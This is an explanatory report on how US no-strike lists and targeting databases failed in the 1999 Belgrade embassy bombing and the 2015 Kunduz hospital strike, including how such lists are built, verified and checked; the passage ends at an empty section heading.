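# Failures of no-strike lists and targeting databases in the Belgrade embassy and Kunduz hospital strikes

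## The two strikes and the checks that failed

A no-strike list records the places a military's forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Before a strike, staff should run a no-strike check, comparing the proposed target's coordinates with the list, and a match should stop the attack. This check failed in two attacks that US officials later investigated at length and explained publicly. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In October 2015, an American gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Both buildings were protected sites, meaning that the laws of war or policy shielded them from attack. In each case, investigators concluded that nobody who ordered or carried out the strike knew what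 the building was.

### The embassy in Belgrade

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to make its government end the repression of Kosovo's Albanians. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, his testimony to a House committee, US deputy secretary of defense John Hamre (1999) said the campaign's aircraft flew over 9,300 strike sorties, attacked more than 900 targets and caused unintended damage 30 times. In ten of those cases, the weapon hit the right target but also killed civilians, as when a passenger train ran onto a bridge just as a bomb arrived. Hamre said the embassy strike differed from the other 29 cases because the planners had a legitimate target but had located it in the wrong building.

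The target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), a Yugoslav agency that bought equipment for the military, at Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade. In *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17*, Thomas Pickering (1999) gave the Chinese government the official US account of what happened. An intelligence officer in Washington tried to locate the headquarters from its address but picked a building about 300 metres away, which was the Chinese embassy. At 11:46 p.m. local time on 7 May, a B-2 stealth bomber from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri dropped 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy. The bombs were Joint Direct Attack Munitions, which steer by satellite navigation to a set of coordinates, and they worked as designed.

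Three Chinese journalists died: Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency, and Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, a married couple, of the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Pickering said 20 embassy staff were injured and the Chinese government said 21, while a committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) estimated 15. According to the committee's report, about fifty people were in the embassy at the time.

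Sources also disagree on the number of bombs. The United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest over Attack* (1999), a press release issued the next day, reports that the Chinese representative spoke of three missiles. StrategyPage's *Balkans* (2004), a short news item on the removal of an unexploded bomb from the embassy attack, gives the number as four. The correct number is five. Pickering gave that figure in Beijing, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* gives the same one, though the two governments agreed on little else about that night. The Chinese statement adds that four exploded immediately, which fits the discovery of an intact bomb years later.

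The Chinese and American accounts disagree about whether the attack was a mistake. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) rejects the American explanation point by point. It argues that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and that a military that updates its target databases often and keeps targets apart from forbidden sites could not have confused the two. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, testified in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) that no one had knowingly targeted the embassy.

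The best support for Tenet comes from the House intelligence committee. Its staff went through the original targeting documents and interviewed several of the officers concerned, and its chairman, Porter Goss, said that nobody involved had ever believed the target was the embassy. However, the committee is itself part of the US government. The tribunal's committee also accepted the explanation and recommended against a criminal investigation, but it worked mainly from public documents and spoke to nobody who had directed or flown the campaign. The United States paid China $4.5 million for the casualties and agreed to pay $28 million for the damage. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

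### The hospital in Kunduz

The Taliban attacked Kunduz on 27 September 2015 and held most of the city a day later. On 29 September MSF sent the coordinates of its hospital to several recipients in the US and NATO chains of command. US special forces and their Afghan partners moved into the city the next day and set up in the police chief's compound, where they fought off repeated attacks.

John Campbell, the general commanding American forces in Afghanistan, summarised the findings of the US inquiry in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015). On the evening of 2 October, the Afghan special forces told the Americans that they meant to clear several sites that night and asked for air support. One site was a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence service, which they believed insurgents occupied. The aircraft overhead was an AC-130U,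 a transport plane fitted with heavy guns, which circles its target and fires from the side. Its crew mistook the hospital for the headquarters. The two were about 400 metres apart, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

The crew began firing at about 2:08 a.m. on 3 October. They had watched the hospital for 68 minutes by then, and they fired 211 rounds at it over the next half hour, according to *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine news report on the investigation. MSF (2015), in a factsheet based on its internal review, describes precise and repeated hits on the main building, which held the intensive care unit, emergency rooms, laboratory and outpatient department. MSF and the military disagree about how long the attack lasted. Campbell said it lasted about 29 minutes, and Central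 Command said it ended at roughly 2:38. MSF says it continued until some time between 3:00 and 3:15.

The US investigation found that at least 30 people had died and 37 had been hurt. On 12 December 2015, three weeks after Campbell approved its report, MSF (2015) raised the number of dead to at least 42: 14 staff, 24 patients and four relatives who had been helping to nurse patients. The later figure is better because the investigators had relied mainly on MSF for their numbers, and MSF's first count was provisional, as the fire had destroyed some of the patient files. Over two more months, MSF interviewed staff and families, checked with the hospitals that had taken in its patients, and found further remains in the rubble. US officials then adopted the new number. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016), a report for the Pentagon's news service, says General Joseph Votel of Central Command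 announced discipline for 16 service members over an attack that killed 42. Campbell had concluded that some of them broke the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but that this did not amount to a war crime because they had not meant to hit a hospital.

### Lists, folders and the four stages of targeting

A satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates precise enough to pick out one building. Planners often start with only a street address, an organisation's name or a description over the radio, and have to work out the coordinates from that, a step called geolocation. Hamre pointed out that its difficulty depends on the target. An oil refinery is easy to recognise from above and appears even on a general map, while an office building in a large city looks like its neighbours.

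Once a place has coordinates, staff can add it to a target list, which contains places or objects proposed or approved for attack. The no-strike list removes places from consideration. In the United States, both lists draw on target databases, which are large stores of records about foreign sites. A hospital or embassy has legal protection whether or not it is on the no-strike list, which is only the military's record of where such places are.

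At the hearing where Tenet testified, Hamre said that the list also "changes every single day" as a campaign moves into new phases, and that staff compare it each day with the strikes planned for the next two days.

Hamre divided American targeting into four stages. In the first, guidance, the president and senior advisers decide how to fight the war, what to avoid, and what a field commander may attack without asking. The guidance for Yugoslavia was clear: "No one had the authority to attack embassies and everybody knew it."

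In the second stage, development, analysts turn a general idea into a specific proposal called a target folder, which reviewers and commanders use to decide on the attack. A field headquarters or agencies in Washington can produce the folder. If it comes from Washington, other intelligence agencies should vet it before it goes forward, which means checking whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. The FDSP folder came from the CIA, which did not normally assemble folders with coordinates on its own.

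The third step is approval, in which senior officers and officials check the folder against the guidance. They ask whether the target is legitimate, how its loss would affect the enemy, and whether attacking at a different hour or from a different direction would spare people nearby. When reviewers asked these questions about the FDSP headquarters, they saw an athletic facility close to the building and chose midnight so that the facility would be empty. They did not ask how the analyst had arrived at the coordinates, because reviewers normally treated the location as settled.

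In the last stage, execution, the crew carries out the mission. A strike can still be called off at this point. Hamre said that in the air war over Yugoslavia, officers further down the chain had authority, by design, to stop an attack that seemed to conflict with the guidance, but not to start one.

These stages describe a strike that staff prepare over days or weeks. The Kunduz strike was close air support, in which an aircraft helps troops on the ground at short notice, and target development and approval took only a few hours of one night. The Afghan force named and described a building. The American ground controller, the soldier who directs aircraft onto targets by radio, passed its coordinates to the gunship. The crew searched for a building that matched the description, and the special forces commander then asked them to fire, which the investigation found he had no authority to do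 in those circumstances. Representative Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat at the 1999 hearing on the Belgrade strike, had already distinguished between these two kinds of strike, arguing that an error by a pilot under fire calls for some sympathy, while an error that goes uncorrected through weeks of planning "demands that we do better."

### Wrong data and unused data

In both strikes, someone mistook one building for another a few hundred metres away, and everyone who handled the target afterwards believed it was military. The no-strike check is meant to catch this kind of error even when nobody doubts that the building is the intended target, because it needs only the coordinates of the place the weapon will hit and a record of the protected sites around it.

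In Belgrade, staff ran the check, but the data were out of date. They entered the supposed location of the FDSP headquarters into several databases to see whether any embassy, hospital, school or place of worship stood nearby. The Chinese embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave its old address, about four miles away, so the search did not flag it. Tenet and Pickering both said that a correct entry would have exposed the error.

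In Kunduz the no-strike data were correct, but nobody checked the target against them. Central Command confirmed that MSF had supplied the correct coordinates and that staff had properly entered the hospital in the no-strike database. The gunship had taken off early for an emergency, without its no-strike materials. One minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters at Bagram Airfield the coordinates of their target, which were those of the hospital. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

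The difference matters for anyone who wants to automate the check. An automated check is a program that compares a proposed strike with data on protected sites and then warns the operator or blocks the attack. The comparison is simple arithmetic on two sets of coordinates, and a computer does not tire, whereas the special forces in Kunduz had been fighting for five nights. But the program relies on the same kind of records that staff used in 1999. With that year's databases, it would have measured about four miles between the aim point and the embassy's old address. The data also has to reach the program. Aboard the gunship over Kunduz, it would have needed a list that the crew had not collected, and the aircraft's equipment for sending and receiving electronic messages had broken down in flight. At Bagram the list was available, but the coordinates arrived only a minute before the attack,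 and a person or another system would still have had to enter them.

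## How a no-strike list is built, stored and checked

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, a body of the country's most senior officers, issues the US military's rules for no-strike lists. The most detailed public version is *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), instruction CJCSI 3160.01B, which the Pentagon has posted in its freedom-of-information reading room. It covers the list itself and the method for estimating how much an attack on a military target would harm nearby civilians.

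The instruction dates from 11 December 2015, ten weeks after the Kunduz strike. Its predecessor, 3160.01A of October 2012, was in force on the night of the strike. The first instruction in the series, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), contains most of the 2015 text's rules on no-strike lists, often in the same words, so the 2012 text very probably had them too. The search that missed the Chinese embassy in 1999 predates all of these instructions.

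A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) dates a newer version, 3160.01C, to 9 April 2018, and Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes it as classified. Another, 3160.01D, followed in 2021. The 2015 text appears to be the latest that the public can read in full, and current practice may differ from it in places.

### From a report to a record

A geographic combatant command, the headquarters that runs US operations in one region of the world, is responsible for the no-strike list. For Afghanistan this was Central Command. The commander approves the list and should appoint one no-strike coordinator to manage it. The list must be kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the national store of general military intelligence on foreign forces and sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the database, which dates from the 1990s, and has been working to replace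 it.

Suppose a medical charity opens a hospital in a disused warehouse, in a provincial capital where US forces are fighting. The database has no record of the hospital, so somebody has to report it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require everyone in the military and the intelligence agencies who learns of a protected site, or "no-strike entity", to report it. They also depend heavily on outsiders. The State Department and allied governments should report where they are working, although the Joint Chiefs' instruction does not bind them, and civilian organisations often know best where the hospitals and schools are.

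The approved way to submit a report is through a web portal connected to MIDB. Charities have no access to the portal, so their staff must pass the information to the no-strike coordinator, who enters it for them. The Joint Chiefs warn commands to expect such reports by fax, phone, e-mail or in person. The 2009 text adds that outside organisations may not be in regular contact with a command, and that the information they send may be incomplete or hard to confirm.

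A useful report gives the site's name, its coordinates and their accuracy, the outline of its grounds, the number of people there, their working hours, and how long the organisation expects to stay. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that street addresses were "of little use" for this purpose. An error in converting an address to coordinates would put the wrong location on the no-strike list.

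The coordinator then submits a nomination, which is a request for a new record. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a companion instruction on preparing targets, a nominated record has the status letter Q in the database until the organisation responsible for that kind of site validates it. Active records are marked A, inactive ones I, and those awaiting deletion P. Only users with the responsible organisation's permission can create, change or delete validated records. An analyst elsewhere who notices a mistake has to file a change request and wait for someone else to act on it.

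The experts for the invented hospital are at the National Center for Medical Intelligence, the part of the DIA responsible for the database's medical categories. Another DIA division covers embassies, schools, religious buildings and humanitarian sites.

The finished record needs an identification number, a name, a position, an outline and a category code. The first part of the number identifies an installation, such as an air base, and the second, a five-character suffix, identifies a facility within it. This lets staff record protected buildings within a military site. A school on an army base must have its own record, with its own outline and code, and staff must assume that it is a school unless they have confirmed otherwise. Without this record, a search of the database at that location will return only the base.

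The Joint Chiefs require the same accuracy for the location of a protected site as for a target. They rank the sources from which analysts may take coordinates. A library of paired satellite images, which let analysts measure positions in three dimensions, ranks highest. Images with a resolution of five or ten metres rank near the bottom, and the instruction describes them as too coarse for the software that estimates damage. In the example, an analyst would use the charity's GPS reading to find the warehouse on a good image and then trace its outline.

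This takes time, and a country may have thousands of such sites. If a target list already exists, analysts use it to decide where to look first for protected sites. Without a target list or other marked area of interest, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals, and then to towns in descending order of population. The invented hospital would be in the second group, while a clinic in a town of fewer than 20,000 people would be in the last. According to the 2009 text, commands cannot count on equally detailed records for countries outside the Pentagon's planning priorities.

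### Category codes and the first list

The category code is a five-digit number that shows what a site is used for. The first digits give the broad type and the later ones narrow it down, so every code starting with 434 is medical and 43410 means a hospital. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity.

| Code | Kind of site | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 43410 | Hospitals | I |
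| 43420 | Medical clinics | I |
| 49610 | Primary and secondary schools | I |
| 77612 | Mosques | I |
| 77810 | Embassies | I |
| 77870 | Non-governmental organisations | I |
| 43600 | Fire stations | II |
| 46230 | Stadiums | II |
| 49720 | Apartment complexes | II |
| 77120 | Markets | II |

Category I, the more sensitive, also includes refugee camps, prisons, dams whose failure would flood civilian areas, plants that could release toxic chemicals, and facilities that support astronauts. Category II covers ordinary civilian sites such as housing, shops, sports grounds, power and water supply, and food storage. Both categories are protected, but a command is more likely to find that a Category II site, such as a power station, also serves the enemy's forces. The 2009 text put any building of unknown purpose in Category II. The corresponding 2015 table has no such entry, but analysts estimating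 damage must still consider a building unless it is clearly uninhabitable.

Staff produce a first list by searching MIDB for a core set of codes within a country. The 2015 instruction gives fourteen codes and groups of codes that every list must include because of the laws of war, among them all medical sites, civilian schools, religious and cultural institutions, and diplomatic premises. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ranked the core codes by their importance for intelligence work, with diplomatic sites first, religious and cultural sites second, and medical sites third. A command can add other codes to suit its rules of engagement, the orders on when its forces may use force.

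The search returns a table with one row per site. The columns include country, identification number, record status, category code, name, coordinates and the method used to derive the coordinates. Staff save the table under a name such as "AFGHANISTAN, CAT I NSL", where NSL stands for no-strike list.

The Joint Chiefs call this first result rudimentary because it can only be as accurate as the codes. The hypothetical hospital will appear whether an analyst has coded it as a hospital or as the premises of a non-governmental organisation, since both codes are in the core set. If the only record for the building still describes a warehouse, the hospital will be missing from the result, and the software will give no warning because the query ran correctly.

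### Who verifies and approves the list

The DIA supervises the organisations that validate the records, and part of their job is to confirm that each site has the right category code. The command should check the records as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name four kinds of database error to look for:

- **City-centre coordinates.** Someone knew which city a site was in but not where, and entered the middle of the city.
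- **Duplicate records.** The same site has several identification numbers or names, so a correction to one record can leave another unchanged.
- **Mismatches.** The identification number belongs to one site and the name to another.
- **Wrong codes.** The category code or the suffix does not fit the site.

The 2009 text included a fifth fault, a single identification number with several category codes. A careful reader can often find any of these faults at a desk by comparing records with one another or with a map.

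A stale record is much harder to find this way. If a hospital has moved, its old record can have the right name, a valid number, the correct code and precise coordinates for a building the hospital no longer uses. The Chinese embassy's entries in 1999 had this kind of fault. Neither version of the instruction lists sites that have moved, closed or changed use among the errors to look for. Both do call for frequent reviews of the list and for organisations to state how long they expect to occupy a building.

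Verification can be slow, so the Joint Chiefs allow a command to add a site to the list before anyone has confirmed it. They call early addition "a prudent action" if the site is at risk, and require staff to identify and locate the site as soon as possible. This is sensible because leaving a hospital off the list can lead to an attack on its patients, which is worse than the delay a mistaken entry may cause in attacking a military building. In the invented case, the coordinator could therefore list the hospital on the day the e-mail arrived.

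Before the commander approves the list, staff should review it with the command's lawyers, its liaison officers from allied forces, its civil affairs staff and the group that connects the command with civilian agencies. The Joint Chiefs let commands limit later reviews to additions and deletions, on the ground that somebody has already verified the original entries. This saves a lot of work, but an entry that was correct at first may not be checked again. The 2009 text required commands to update the list at least once a year, while the 2015 text leaves the timing to each command.

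In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also encouraged commands to generate the list automatically. A commander approves such a list by approving the category codes and the automated process. A new hospital is added as soon as its record is in the database, without waiting for the next review. But nobody at the command has to read the individual entries, so the quality of the list depends almost entirely on the people who maintain the records.

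### Getting the list to the people who need it

The list is also distributed mainly through MIDB. The database replicates continuously between sites, so a unit with a connection can see the current list without anyone sending it. The commander must distribute the list to subordinate and supporting commands as often as the pace of operations requires, and those commands must pass it down to every level.

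Some allied forces and other units have no connection to the database. As back-up methods, the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe posting the list on a web page, e-mailing it, or sending it as a formal military message. These methods deliver a copy that can become out of date, and the Joint Chiefs warn that any delay in passing on changes raises the risk of unintended harm. Their instruction leaves it to subordinate commanders to get the list from a unit's headquarters to an aircraft's crew, a step that failed for the gunship over Kunduz.

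Staff at a headquarters can load the list into the software used to follow a battle. The instruction names two such systems, the Global Command and Control System and the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System. They display the list alongside the orders for planned strikes, as an overlay of marks on a map or satellite image. This is the last step for the invented hospital. The charity's e-mail has led to a mark over one building on the commander's screen, linked to a name, a number and a code.

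The Joint Chiefs consider the overlay particularly useful for dynamic targeting, or attacks on targets that come up during operations rather than in advance planning. A mark on the overlay helps only if someone looks at the right part of the screen or types in the proposed target's coordinates.

### The check before an attack

A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction requires staff to check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack, and repeats the requirement for dynamic targets. It assigns this work to the combatant command but does not name the post or headquarters that must do it for a particular strike. A separate passage makes commanders, attack controllers, weapons operators and intelligence analysts all responsible for locating targets accurately and identifying protected sites near them, so each can reasonably assume that another has done it.

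The instruction normally requires a command to remove a site from the no-strike list before attacking it. The command may skip this step if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site for a military purpose and the attack is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the site. These exceptions concern a building that the attackers know is protected, or at least know is the source of the fire, so they do not help a crew that has confused one building with another.

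Besides the no-strike check, staff estimate the likely harm to civilians around the target. The method starts from five questions. Staff ask whether someone has positively identified the target, whether protected sites or civilians are within range of the weapon's effects, and whether a different weapon or method of attack would spare them. If it would not, they ask how many casualties are likely. They also ask whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the military gain, or whether a higher commander should decide.

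The first question matters most in cases like Belgrade and Kunduz. According to its footnote, which cites reports from operations, most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentified targets. Yet the analyst who makes the estimate only confirms that someone else has identified the target, then looks for civilians and protected sites around it. If the target is actually a hospital, the analyst may examine the neighbouring houses carefully without considering the hospital itself. The no-strike check covers this gap because it starts from the target's own coordinates.

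Commands should also ensure that the imagery used for an estimate is no more than 90 days old. The operation's commander can extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. If an analyst has no imagery from the past 90 days, the commander must be told of the added risk. The analyst should also search the image for protected sites missing from the no-strike list, especially Category I sites.

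The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in another footnote that the 90-day and 180-day periods do not imply any standard for refreshing the database. Staff can therefore meet the rule with a photograph from last week and still compare the target with a record that nobody has reviewed for years. The new photograph may not reveal that the record is out of date, because a warehouse that has become a hospital can look much the same from above unless hospital staff have marked its roof or ambulances are parked outside.

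The 2015 text does not require the formal estimate for guns of up to 105 mm that aircraft aim and fire directly at the ground. Its examples include 40 mm and 105 mm guns of the kinds that AC-130 gunships carry. The stated reason is that the danger from such guns depends much more on where the rounds land than on the size of each explosion. The no-strike check is still required. Because these rules exempt a gunship from the formal estimate and its imagery requirement, checking the target against the no-strike list becomes more important.

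### One database for both lists

MIDB also holds commands' target lists, along with the results of vetting and the decisions to approve targets. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, analysts take the basic contents of a target folder from the database, including the site's identification number, name, category code, location and description. If they find something elsewhere that MIDB lacks, they must add it. The no-strike list is a separate product with the opposite purpose, but staff draw it from the same records.

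The coordinates in these records often mark the approximate centre of a site, so folders that use them must label them "for reference only". If the point does not fall on the facility, an analyst has to derive new coordinates. For an attack with satellite-guided weapons, specially certified staff measure a more exact aim point from imagery.

Keeping the target lists and the no-strike list in one place makes them easier to compare. The command must compare them whenever one changes, and shared identification numbers show whether a site is on both. Where a protected building stands inside a military site, the two can have the same installation number, with different suffixes and category codes to tell them apart. The instruction on targets also allows a command to move a site from one list to the other. If reviewers find that a proposed target is not a valid military one, they remove it from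 the target lists, and in some cases it goes on the no-strike list.

If the enemy begins to use a protected site for military purposes, staff add a second record with a military category code and keep the original beside it. Hospitals have extra legal protection because they can lose their protected status only after a warning has gone unheeded. If a site shows no sign of returning to civilian use after twelve months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commands to have its no-strike record removed, which leaves only the military one. The responsible analysts should keep the site under review. If they do not, and a former hospital reopens, a search for hospitals by category code will miss it.

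The shared source also weakens the comparison between the lists, which can reveal contradictions within the database but not a mistake that both lists inherit from it. Suppose that the warehouse in the example once belonged to the enemy's army, and that MIDB records it as a supply depot. If the charity's report arrives and an analyst creates a hospital record, the building will have two records, and a comparison should reveal the conflict. If the report never arrives, only the depot record will exist. A search for military sites will then return the building, but a search for protected sites will miss it, so the comparison will show no conflict even though both lists are wrong.

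Vetting offers a better chance of catching such a mistake, because the reviewers can draw on their own intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list four standard participants: the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery. The agencies vote on whether the folder describes the target accurately, including its location and function. Each judges only the evidence in its own field and abstains if it has nothing relevant. They normally have ten working days to review a batch of about twenty targets, and should answer an urgent request within 48 hours. Commanders may skip vetting, although the Joint Chiefs advise against it.

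These rules would apply if an agency proposed a folder like the one that led to the Belgrade strike to a military command today. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, notes that they do not govern the CIA's own lethal operations. The rules would have helped little in a strike as hurried as the one in Kunduz.

The targeting instruction also requires a command to set an age limit for the intelligence behind its targets. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the target comes off the list and should be vetted and approved again before it returns. The no-strike instruction sets no comparable limit. There is good reason not to remove hospitals automatically, since they would lose their protection merely because nobody had found time to review them. A better equivalent would be a deadline for confirming that each site is still there. Without one, if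 the invented hospital moves across the city and nobody reports it, the list will go on protecting an empty warehouse while the new building has no entry.

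## How the embassy in Belgrade was given the target's coordinates

In April 1999 the CIA proposed the headquarters of the FDSP, the Yugoslav military's purchasing agency, as a target. It was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*. The proposal came from its Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that tracked the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The division's staff had no experience choosing bombing targets and no expertise in the Balkans.

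Steven Lee Myers of the New York Times reported these details about the division in April 2000, after the newspaper had interviewed more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe. *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, by the media-watch group FAIR, summarizes his findings. FAIR had urged the newspaper to investigate claims that the strike was deliberate. Myers found no evidence that it was, although he called the officials' account a "bizarre chain of missteps."

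His sources said the division had acted on its own initiative. Swan's Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy* (2000) says the planners of the military campaign had wanted the CIA's help in finding targets. Both accounts could be true if the request went to the agency as a whole. William Arkin, a former army intelligence officer who studied the bombing sites, told Salon in *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000) that the CIA knew of the FDSP because the agency received notice of contracts to sell grain to Iraq, and the FDSP had won some of them.

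### From an address to a building

The CIA had the right address for its target, Bulevar Umetnosti 2. Three days after the strike, intelligence officials told reporters at the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) that several sources had supplied it. The CIA then had to find the address on a map.

The main map was a 1997 edition from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), then the Pentagon's map-making agency. It had no street numbers and showed an unnamed building where the bombs later fell. A 1992 map that the officials also discussed showed no building there. Both maps put the Chinese embassy at its former address in old Belgrade. The ICTY committee found that the CIA had also used two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996. None of the three maps used in the search marked the FDSP.

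The analyst therefore worked from other buildings in the area whose addresses the CIA already knew. The committee called the techniques intersection and resection, which soldiers learn for land navigation. In intersection, someone takes compass bearings to a distant object from two known positions and draws both lines on a map. The object lies where the lines cross. In resection, someone finds their own position by taking bearings to two landmarks and drawing lines back from them. The committee considered both techniques suitable for locating distant or inaccessible objects, but not for aerial targeting, because they give only an approximate position.

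Both techniques normally start from directions measured on the ground. A street address supplies no direction, so the analyst needed another way to draw the lines. TIME's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*, a news item on Tenet's testimony, describes the method as comparing the sequence of numbers on a parallel street. Myers's sources described it similarly, and one official told him that choosing a target on that basis was "incomprehensible."

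According to TIME, the CIA searched its files after the strike and found an accurate map, which a Belgrade bank had given away as advertising.

### How street numbers can mislead

Neither the Pentagon briefing nor the tribunal's committee gives the addresses the analyst started from, but an invented example can show how the method goes wrong. Suppose an analyst wants to find 20 River Street on a map that has no house numbers. The map shows River Street and Mill Street, one block to the north, both running east from the same avenue.

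The analyst knows from other files that number 10 Mill Street is 100 metres from the avenue and number 50 is 500 metres from it. The numbers therefore rise by one every ten metres, which puts number 20 at 200 metres. The analyst draws a line from that point straight across to River Street and finds a large building with no name.

This works only if the numbers on both streets have the same spacing and run in the same direction. If River Street had larger plots, with one number every 25 metres, number 20 would be 500 metres from the avenue. That is 300 metres beyond the building on the analyst's line, which would be number 8. The same error would occur if River Street were 700 metres long and its numbers rose every ten metres from the far end, but the building on the line would then be number 50.

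Nothing on the map would reveal the mistake. Checking a third parallel street might even seem to confirm the answer, if its numbers ran like those on Mill Street. One known address on River Street itself would be far more useful. If the analyst learned that number 8 stood 200 metres from the avenue, the error would be obvious.

The analyst then finds the nameless building on a satellite photograph and measures its position to within a few metres. Anyone who reads the coordinates later sees a precise location and cannot tell from them that the choice of building was a guess. In Belgrade, the chosen building was four buildings away from the right one, Arkin told Salon.

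### What the photographs could confirm

Staff examined overhead photographs of the building before the strike. Garamone (1999) writes in *Cohen*, a report for the Pentagon's news service, that planners were looking for a large, fenced compound. Both the FDSP headquarters and the embassy fitted that description, so the planners had no basis in the photographs for choosing one over the other.

At the Department of Defense briefing, officials described the embassy as a five- or six-storey building beside a lower, flat one that resembled a warehouse. They said that nothing about it would "scream embassy" and that many Yugoslav military sites also had fences. An imagery analyst would have found that the building's outline matched the one on the map. That match shows that the map-makers drew the building correctly, but not who was using it.

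A senior intelligence official later told Myers that any imagery expert should have seen that the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building. It is hard to choose between this account and the one given at the briefing, because the officials there were defending their agencies and Myers's source already knew what the building was. Even if an expert might have become suspicious, the photographs could not have shown that the FDSP was inside.

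### A folder without the method

The CIA analyst downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Myers, this made the proposal look more advanced than it was. The target folder contained coordinates for the FDSP but no explanation of how anyone had arrived at them.

Hamre considered this omission a larger failure than the analyst's choice of technique. He told Congress that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had described the method. No one can test that claim, but it is plausible. An officer who read that the position came from the numbering of nearby streets would have had a specific reason to ask for better evidence, which the coordinates alone did not provide.

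The proposal then passed through the staff of the Joint Chiefs, the US European Command and NATO headquarters in Brussels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*, published three days after the strike. An official told the newspaper that reviewers at each stage considered whether the target was appropriate and whether anything nearby, such as a hospital, school or embassy, should be spared. Reviewers could answer both questions without finding out whether the FDSP was at the coordinates.

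The extra reviewers added little protection against this error because they all began with the same folder and the same belief about the building. General Jean-Pierre Kelche, France's chief of defence staff, told the New York Times that he had not objected to the strike because he had heard the target was an arms storage facility.

Officials gave conflicting answers about whether anyone had checked the location. At the Department of Defense briefing, a reporter asked whether staff went back to confirm that the coordinates matched the address. An official replied that "in retrospect there should be a multi-step process to ensure that," and said the reviewers had mainly discussed the target's value and the danger to its surroundings. An official later said that staff double-check both the coordinates and the no-strike list.

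The ICTY committee's findings help reconcile these answers. Reviewers did check the coordinates, but they compared the target's data sheet with information that a NIMA analyst had entered in the database. The committee called this process circular. The check could have caught a mistyped digit but not accurate coordinates for the wrong building, because the data sheet and the database entry both relied on the original identification. The search for protected sites nearby might still have stopped the strike, but the embassy's record was out of date.

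### The officer who doubted the location

One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the FDSP headquarters. According to FAIR's summary of Myers's account, he worked for the CIA and had no authority to review targets. Eight days before the strike, he telephoned a NIMA official and said he had heard informally that the FDSP was about 1,000 yards south of the building on the target list. The official tried to arrange a meeting between him and the analyst who had located the target, but it never took place.

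A few days later, NIMA sent the doubting officer six more images of the building. They convinced him it was not the FDSP, and he raised the matter with military officers in Naples. Those officers later said he had not made his questions sound serious enough for them to take the target off the list. The tribunal's committee also describes a series of missed opportunities and says the concern never reached the senior managers who might have intervened.

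The officer was right about the building, although 1,000 yards is about three times the distance that Pickering gave. His information was second-hand, so it was easy to discount when several headquarters had approved the target. The officers in Naples had no folder showing that the approved location was an estimate. If they had known how weak the evidence for that location was, even an informal doubt might have delayed the strike.

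### How often this happened

Targeting staff had located hundreds of other targets without a known error of this kind. Hamre told Congress in July 1999 that NATO had attacked over 900 targets with more than 24,000 bombs and missiles. He divided the 30 cases of unintended damage as follows:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The weapon damaged the intended target but also killed civilians | 10 |
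| Human error led to an attack on the wrong target | 3 |
| Equipment failed | 2 |
| Investigators had not yet established whether a person or a machine was at fault | 14 |
| Planners placed a legitimate target in the wrong building | 1 |
| Total | 30 |

The last case is the embassy, which Hamre said was the only one of the 900 targets that staff had misidentified during target development. He listed the three attacks on wrong targets separately, which implies that those mistakes happened later, but he did not describe them. His statement was provisional because 14 cases were still unexplained, and he qualified it with "to my knowledge."

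He also said that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9 percent of them. One error in 900 is a rate of about 0.1 percent, if no other such error went unnoticed. But this average covers easy targets such as refineries and railway yards as well as office buildings in cities. It also combines the work of experienced targeting staff with that of a CIA office new to the task, and the CIA got the location wrong for the only target it proposed in the campaign.

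### Whether anyone adopted Hamre's remedy

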